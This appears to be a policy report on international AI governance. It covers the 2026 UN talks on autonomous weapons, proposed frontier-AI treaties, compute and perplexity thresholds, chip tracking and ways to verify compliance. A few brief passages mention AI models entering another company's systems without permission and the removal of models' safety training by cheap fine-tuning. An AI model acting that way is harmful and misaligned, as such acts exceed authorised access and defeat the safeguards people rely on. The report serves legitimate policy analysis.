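In 2023 the parties gave the experts the firmer task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025), without deciding its legal form in advance. The group adopted the elements on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising them on the final day, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final text still calls for human judgement and control.

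In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. When the CCW's next review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to observers such as the EU and civil society groups. Delegates negotiated behind closed doors for much of the week and reached a deal early on Saturday 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

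### What the tiers would contain

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (the laws of war), has proposed one of the most specific versions of the two tiers. International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since the targets might be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears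 that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Its draft ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines.

In the second tier, armies could use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because these remain military objects over time. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a lawful target at that moment, but by the afternoon it may be carrying children.

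The experts' September text has fewer specific limits. These examples show how the two approaches would probably differ:

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | Experts' text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Regulated | Regulated |
| Drone that searches a battlefield for tanks | Regulated | Regulated |
| Drone that attacks buses carrying troops | Not permitted | Depends on whether the attack would be lawful |
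| Drone that hunts people in uniform | Banned | Depends on whether the attack would be lawful |
| Weapon that cannot obey the laws of war | Banned | Banned |

The last row adds little to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so opponents of a treaty can fairly ask why states need to ban them again. Austria answers that without a common text each army will interpret the old rules for itself. A shared interpretation would be a real but modest benefit. The ban on targeting people would change much more, but it was missing even from the July draft, before the final cuts.

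Each government would also classify its own weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it, but they do not have to show the results to anyone. By contrast, when an AI developer classifies its own product under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can ask to see its reasoning.

### What blocked agreement

The CCW's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last limited the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the convention's rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions.

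The veto gives a state more protection than it needs, because a new CCW protocol binds only the parties that accept it. Russia could have let the others negotiate a binding protocol and then declined to join. By objecting, it kept them from making rules in the CCW at all. A protocol could still have hurt Russia by making its weapons look illegitimate, which may be why it objected. Supporters of consensus answer that rules have little value unless they include the countries whose militaries build the weapons. South Korea and Japan stressed this at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

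Definitions caused trouble for years. The experts' December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That includes a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever looks like a tank, but not a missile that follows a tank a soldier has picked out on a screen, because a human selected the target. A system that proposes targets to an officer who approves each one after a few seconds is harder to classify, because a human has intervened but perhaps without exercising any real judgement.

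States also disagreed over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom supported it, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Russia objected that the phrase was subjective, and the United States objected that humanitarian law contained no such requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The September text settled the dispute by tying control to compliance with existing law. Italy's delegate noted that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", which leaves each army wide discretion.

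Autonomous weapons are also useful to armies. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when the link fails. Autonomy also reduces the number of operators an army needs. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target, one operator can approve three strikes a minute. An army that wanted 60 drones to strike within the same minute would need 20 operators, or none if the drones selected targets without human approval. Under a rule that humans must approve each strike, an army would therefore need more operators as it used more drones at once.

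Even a clear ban would be hard to verify. The CCW has no inspectorate, and inspectors would struggle with software anyway. Two drones with the same hardware might differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for an operator's approval, and soldiers could change that setting minutes after an inspector left. Investigators could examine a drone's records after a suspicious strike, but the army that launched it would hold those records and could alter them. A ban on targeting people might be a little easier to check, because a captured drone may still contain its target profiles.

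### What the governments and the Red Cross want

Russia led the resistance in November. It argues that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further pre-emptive bans. It also says that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. The claim about harm has some merit, since a machine does not panic or take revenge. But that benefit depends on how well the weapon recognises its targets, and Russia opposed a requirement that the weapons be reliable.

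The United States makes a more procedural case. Its delegation told the September meeting that rapid technological change had made the weapons hard to define, and that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applied. It suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable, saying that states can agree on treaties in 15 months. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise. The Americans also mentioned that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had recently discussed human control over such weapons, but still would not commit to a binding treaty.

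China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, and the Guardian counted it among the states open to a new protocol in November. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A Chinese working paper from 2022 may help to explain this. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, compared it with other proposals. In the paper, China accepts two tiers but gives "unacceptable" weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, act with no human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be banned. An army could then avoid the ban by adding an off switch, so China could support a ban on those terms with little effect on its own forces.

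India wants the experts to have plenty of time to continue their discussions. It warned the September meeting against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that states face different security realities.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at the November conference and wanted to finish a treaty within a year. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, because negotiators compromise only when they are working towards a definite result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The Red Cross also wanted negotiations in 2027, and thought the experts' July draft was enough to start them even though two provisions were missing.

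Some supporters considered how to reassure the military powers. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for rules that would also assure states that restraint would not make them less secure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). None of the main proposals explains how a treaty without inspections could give that assurance.

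### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments have twice before moved negotiations out of the CCW because of a deadlock. In 1996 its parties restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty banning the weapons in May 2008.

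The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty, but both treaties had considerable effects. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. The treaties also had some influence in countries that had not joined. The last American maker of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them.

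War has weakened both treaties. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to the Ukrainian army. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from countries that refuse to join, probably sooner. Armies could give up mines partly because they had other ways to defend a border, but many expect to rely more on autonomous drones each year.

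Leaving can also prevent a weaker agreement that includes the major powers. In 2011 the CCW's parties considered a protocol banning cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States backed it, but states that had joined the stricter treaty helped to block it because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. It is unclear whether adopting or blocking the protocol would have saved more civilians, since the weaker ban would have applied to old stocks in countries that still refuse the stricter one.

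Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a special conference. That would take 65 of the 128, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate. But the article requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it would still have a veto.

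The General Assembly has no such veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes in October 2026 suggest that a similar move on autonomous weapons could succeed. But South Africa, which supports negotiating a treaty, warned in September that moving negotiations out of the CCW would deepen the divisions.

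### How far the case applies to civilian AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would require governments to limit their own armies, while a treaty on civilian AI would mostly require them to limit companies, which they already do. The EU was able to regulate hiring software in 27 countries partly because its AI Act exempts military systems. Trade pressure also works better on companies. Foreign governments can refuse to buy an uncertified chatbot, but refusing to buy Russia's drones would not make its military comply.

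The failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence against a treaty on hiring tools or deepfakes, but stronger evidence against limits on the most capable general-purpose models, because armies use those too. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A treaty that delayed the release of such a model might also delay its military use, and defence ministries would have the same reasons to object as they had in Geneva.

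The experts revised one draft for more than two years, leaving its legal status open, until the United States, Russia and China had all accepted a common description of the weapons. Negotiators on frontier AI could define dangerous capabilities in the same way. But this method also lets governments that oppose a treaty accept the definitions and then refuse to make them binding, as Russia and the United States did in November.

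## Proposed treaties for frontier AI based on capability or computing power

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would cover only the few frontier AI models that might cause a catastrophe. National law would still govern everyday uses such as hiring software and police cameras. States would therefore not have to agree on which uses of AI are unfair, and only a handful of companies would have new duties. OpenAI's leaders made a similar case in 2023, calling for strict oversight of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and warning that applying such standards to much weaker systems would "water down the focus", The Decoder reported.

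However, these treaties would do nothing about biased hiring tools or job losses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) excludes harms to the labour market and the environment because the proposals it reviews do not address them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would set a threshold for the computing power used in training. A government safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during its training, with access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check how well the developer protects the model against theft and manages risk. The institute could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks stay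 below a set level.

If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse or loss of human control, its government would have to make the developer pause. A company whose models satisfied the institutes could keep building larger ones.

The institutes would set and revise the threshold. Other proposals give specific numbers, which differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Some drafts also reserve the most dangerous work for a joint international laboratory. Under Bilge's draft, only that laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory. They want the treaty to cover military models too, and think it could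 work only if both the United States and China joined.

It is less clear who would decide on a pause. An institute may lack the access and security clearances to test a foreign company's model, so the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. An American body would then judge American models and a Chinese body Chinese ones, and each would answer to a government that wants its own companies to win. Foreign regulators similarly relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. When the proposal appeared, China had no official safety institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

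### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt that does not depend on a model failing a test. The institute, an American non-profit, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods.

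Under their draft, developers could train models with fewer than 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training. Nobody could train a model above 10^24. Developers had already passed that ceiling by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would still let people use existing models.

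To enforce the ceiling, member states would locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the rate used in the nuclear comparison, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations per chip per year, 16 unmonitored chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. They could pass the approval line of 10^22 in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. The chip limit would therefore work well for enforcing the ban but poorly for enforcing the approval rule.

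The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise keep making models more capable within the same computing limit. States would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes monitoring harder. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, so governments could look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also examine the methods developers use in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research.

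The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding obligations in stages.

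### An "IAEA for AI" with an "NPT for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, an arrangement similar to the nuclear suppliers' export rules.

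Stockpiling chips would not protect a country from the pressure for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The companies that control the hardest steps in making these chips are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could start the scheme. Only about one chip in 400,000 is of the most advanced AI type, and trade in ordinary electronics could continue.

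The new agency would begin with voluntary comparisons between national institutes and move slowly towards inspecting data centres. The IAEA took a similar route, and its members did not settle on a standard inspection agreement until thirteen years after founding it.

The main weakness of the proposed agency is that China would probably not join. The paper, written in 2024, predicted that rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over American chip export controls and fears of espionage would limit membership to American allies. It argues that the agreement would not be hostile to China, because export controls already deny China these chips and the agreement would offer a way to earn them. But the Chinese government would have to open its AI industry to an organisation designed by its main rival. Withholding chips also has limits. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites DeepSeek-R1,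 which a Chinese company built under severe export restrictions, as evidence that the controls cannot by themselves prevent the development of highly capable models.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

Supporters of "red lines" want states to agree to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain actions by AI systems. The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach such an agreement, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments have not reached one, with less than four weeks left before that deadline.

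The call does not specify the red lines. It calls for lines that are clear and verifiable, build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and apply to every provider of advanced AI. Leaving the lines open helped the call accommodate people with different worries, but it postponed the hardest negotiation. The dangers it names range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. States could plausibly ban the use of AI to help design a pandemic virus, but it is hard to see what single act a rule against mass unemployment would forbid.

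| Proposal | What triggers a duty | Resulting duty | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A training run above a compute threshold | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National safety institutes |
| Superintelligence agreement | A run above 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring | Authorities of the member states |
| | A run above 10^24 operations, or research towards superintelligence | Prohibition | Authorities of the member states |
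| | More than 16 advanced chips in one place | Monitored facility | Authorities of the member states |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A country's purchase of many advanced chips | Meeting the agency's standards | International AI Agency |
| Red lines | A forbidden use or behaviour | To be negotiated | To be negotiated |

Authorities can act on chip purchases and planned training runs before a dangerous model exists, but doing so will also affect many harmless models. A forbidden behaviour is much better evidence of danger, but the harm may have begun before anyone observes it. If a treaty had banned AI systems from entering other people's computers without permission, OpenAI's models would have broken the rule when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but the rule would not have prevented the break-in. Bans on specific behaviours therefore need an earlier warning threshold, which negotiators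 would have to base on compute or capability tests.

### How a compute threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A tenfold fall requires log2(10), or about 3.3 halvings:

8 months × 3.3 ≈ 27 months

A model that first took 10^26 operations to train would then take only 10^25 a little over two years later, so a developer could train it without reaching the threshold in California's law.

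Scher and colleagues use a slightly faster estimated rate. They cite research from 2024 that found the required computing fell threefold each year, which amounts to halving every 7.6 months and a tenfold drop in about 25 months. That rate is an average over several years, and a single invention can have a much larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing about sevenfold.

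The parties could review the threshold often. Miotti and Wasil propose a yearly meeting in Geneva, and other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that evaluators give models a broad set of tests and that the parties lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's score with less computing power. If a score that once took 10^26 operations now took 5 × 10^25, they would halve the threshold.

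But a falling threshold covers more people each year. At a threefold annual improvement, after four years the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored could do in one year work that takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations today, which is above the EU's line for systemic risk. Governments would eventually have to monitor small companies and university laboratories, and perhaps home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this worse than restricting research, and it is their strongest argument for such restrictions. That argument depends on the trend continuing for many years, which is uncertain.

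### Capability tests and their weak points

Tiers based on capability would not become outdated as training gets cheaper, because a dangerous skill is just as dangerous when it costs less to produce. Evaluators might ask a model questions about growing viruses, have it try to break into a practice network, or test whether it can copy itself to another computer. However, scores change with the wording of the prompts, and nobody can foresee every dangerous skill to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

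A high score can also be hard to interpret. A model that answers a biology exam correctly may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, because laboratory work requires skills that the exam does not test. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommends starting from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical minister to halt a project, such as a randomised trial comparing how far beginners get with and without the model. Such a trial would take months, and its organisers would have to ensure that nobody came close to making a real weapon.

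Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. Regulators already require this for nuclear plants. But Miotti and Wasil concede that no one can yet explain how a large model reaches its conclusions, so in practice regulators would have to accept a broader assessment of risk.

Even well-run tests give wide ranges. METR, a research organisation in California, gives models programming tasks and estimates how long a human would need for the hardest ones they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. If a treaty had placed its strictest tier at 24 hours, the developer could have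 cited this result to argue that the model fell below the threshold, and a rival government to argue that it was above.

A treaty might also limit how fast AI improves, which would require a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists. A rise from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark may be a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 50 to 60. This objection matters less for a threshold based on one concrete skill, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, because evaluators need to know only whether the model can do it.

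### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that needs no list of skills. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text that the developer kept out of training. Lower is better, and developers usually report its logarithm:

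log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If a model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the average would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company reached about 0.76, its model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is normal, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI better. One such improvement would be a successor to the current practice of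 reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could move as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. A treaty could specify both. Altman and Pachocki also called in 2026 for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

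Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good predictor with a third of the operations, the compute figure falls but perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone.

Its weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki acknowledges several. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Some text is unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small gains near it may bring large jumps in ability. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code.

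Perplexity also doesn't measure anything done after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A treaty based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

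A limit on perplexity could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If the limit were 0.75, a company whose model scored 0.76 could stop pretraining and use all its computing power for reinforcement learning in hacking. The model would become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

Some of the problems have partial solutions. A neutral laboratory could keep the test texts secret and measure prediction per character, so that differences in how models divide text into tokens would not matter. Companies would still have to let the laboratory run their models. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, which would make the limit harder to get around if those evaluations also measured the effects of later training.

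### How others could check compliance

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check compliance with a treaty, followed by remote sensing, on-site inspections and, last, technology built into chips.

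Customs and sales records could feed a registry that follows each advanced chip from factory to data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it. A registry would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began. American prosecutors broke up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. A single buyer using all of them together could have completed a training run of 10^25 operations in about two months.

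Chips could also help to prove their location. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of that computer. This would expose a chip that had been moved to another continent, but would not show what it was computing.

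Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 32,000 chips that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in three months would draw about 48 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellites with infrared cameras could find such a site, but sixteen chips would draw only 24 kilowatts and go unnoticed. Power use also indicates little about a site's purpose, because a data centre that serves a popular chatbot uses electricity too.

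Inspectors inside a data centre could check whether operators were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing access to the chips at first. Companies would worry about exposing their secrets, so inspectors could open only a random sample of racks to check the monitoring equipment for tampering. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permit. This technology still needs development, and the chips already in use today would need new parts or replacement. Inspections of declared sites would miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA found in Iraq.

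Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could identify their customers and report large jobs, much as banks report suspicious payments. A customer could avoid being reported by splitting a large job into smaller ones across several providers. To detect this, the providers would have to share their records with a common authority.

Audits cover what happens inside AI companies. Scholefield and colleagues propose that outsiders do the checking, because developers have an interest in reassuring results. A private firm can run standard tests on a model's answers. Examining its weights may expose secrets about weapons-related skills, so government staff with security clearances are better suited to that work. But auditors see only the models a company shows them.

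Whistleblowers are probably the best check on forbidden research, which needs few chips and produces little that a satellite could see. Outsiders learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from defectors. But whistleblowers are least likely to come forward in the countries that punish them most severely. Together, these methods would make a secret training run of 10^26 operations very difficult, but they would be much less effective against a small team with a better algorithm.

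### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model and run them. An inspector can make a company stop offering a model on its website, but cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply through fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of commercial and open models with as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Such a change takes almost no computing power, so it falls far below every proposed threshold. It also creates no duties under the EU's rules for model providers, which cover people who modify a model only if the change is significant.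 The European Commission judges significance largely by computing power.

A treaty would therefore have to apply before a model is released. Its parties could require tests that include an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, and forbid developers from publishing the weights if the model had a listed dangerous capability without them. These rules would not affect models already in circulation. OpenAI expects open models from around the world to come steadily closer to today's frontier and to become widely available.

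Gomes objects to strict limits on release for another reason. For many poorer countries, downloading a model is the most practical way to adapt AI to their own languages and public services without sending data abroad. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. If treaty members cut off these downloads, Gomes expects users in poorer countries to turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored suppliers. Gomes would keep the weights available and build the controls into the chips that run them, but this would work only for new chips, and smaller models already run on ordinary computers.

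### Cost and lost benefits

A halt at 10^24 operations would have serious drawbacks. Pachocki's account implies that better pretraining contributed much to the models now producing new mathematics, and similar systems might help to find medicines. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up useful capabilities, end the American lead and hurt financial markets, but argue that people could keep existing models and build narrow ones, and that the danger outweighs the loss. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

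The survey measures expert worry, which does not establish how likely the outcome is. People who think the risk is closer to one in ten thousand will find a halt of decades unreasonable. Even if the risk is 10 percent, the case for the agreement depends on how much of that risk it would remove, since a secret project might still succeed.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is much less restrictive, because it stops development only after a bad finding. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for one, because nobody can predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, and once a developer has trained such a model, governments must control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. This is a good reason to set thresholds cautiously, but it does not show that the right threshold is 10^24, which developers have passed many times without the catastrophe the agreement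 aims to prevent.

### Concentration of power

Governments that track chips and interview researchers could use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They propose restricting monitoring to narrow purposes, making it transparent and placing it under several governments. Those safeguards would be hard to enforce in China, whose participation the agreement requires.

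The proposed treaties would also give some states more power than others. Scher and colleagues give the two leading AI countries the first seats on their council because no agreement can work without them. The Secure Chips Agreement would let only some countries buy the best chips, and its proposer expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent that. The NPT faced the same complaint but kept nearly all its members, partly by offering them nuclear technology. An AI treaty could likewise offer access to computing power and approved models.

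### Holdouts

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Under their proposed treaty, members would deny chips to states that stayed out and impose sanctions on those that built forbidden models. If that failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. A government might read this as a threat to bomb its data centres, which would give it another reason not to declare them.

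A member could also break the agreement openly. Because existing chips would stay in place, it could expel the inspectors and start training at once. At the rate assumed earlier, a million chips could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Real training would take longer because the work does not spread evenly over that many chips, but other governments might still have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version in which states would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose most of the AI services that the milder version lets them keep.

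## The diplomacy of 2026: why states disagree about AI risk

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 national statements, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. By early December, governments had issued several declarations and signed a treaty founding an organisation, but they had not agreed on binding duties for frontier AI. The United States and China had also worked on a way to warn each other of AI incidents.

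### The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly has set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions, assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all 193 member states discuss policy alongside companies, academics and campaigners.

The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel found that the capacity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to do software work doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. At those rates, capacity multiplies by about three to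 eight in a year.

The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate but may act too late if they wait for it to become clear. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. That restraint may help governments that distrust one another accept the same facts. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

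The dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a working-level adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

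At a private meeting later that month, several experts called the dialogue the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has given the panel three years but has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The Chinese-led organisation and the American partnership

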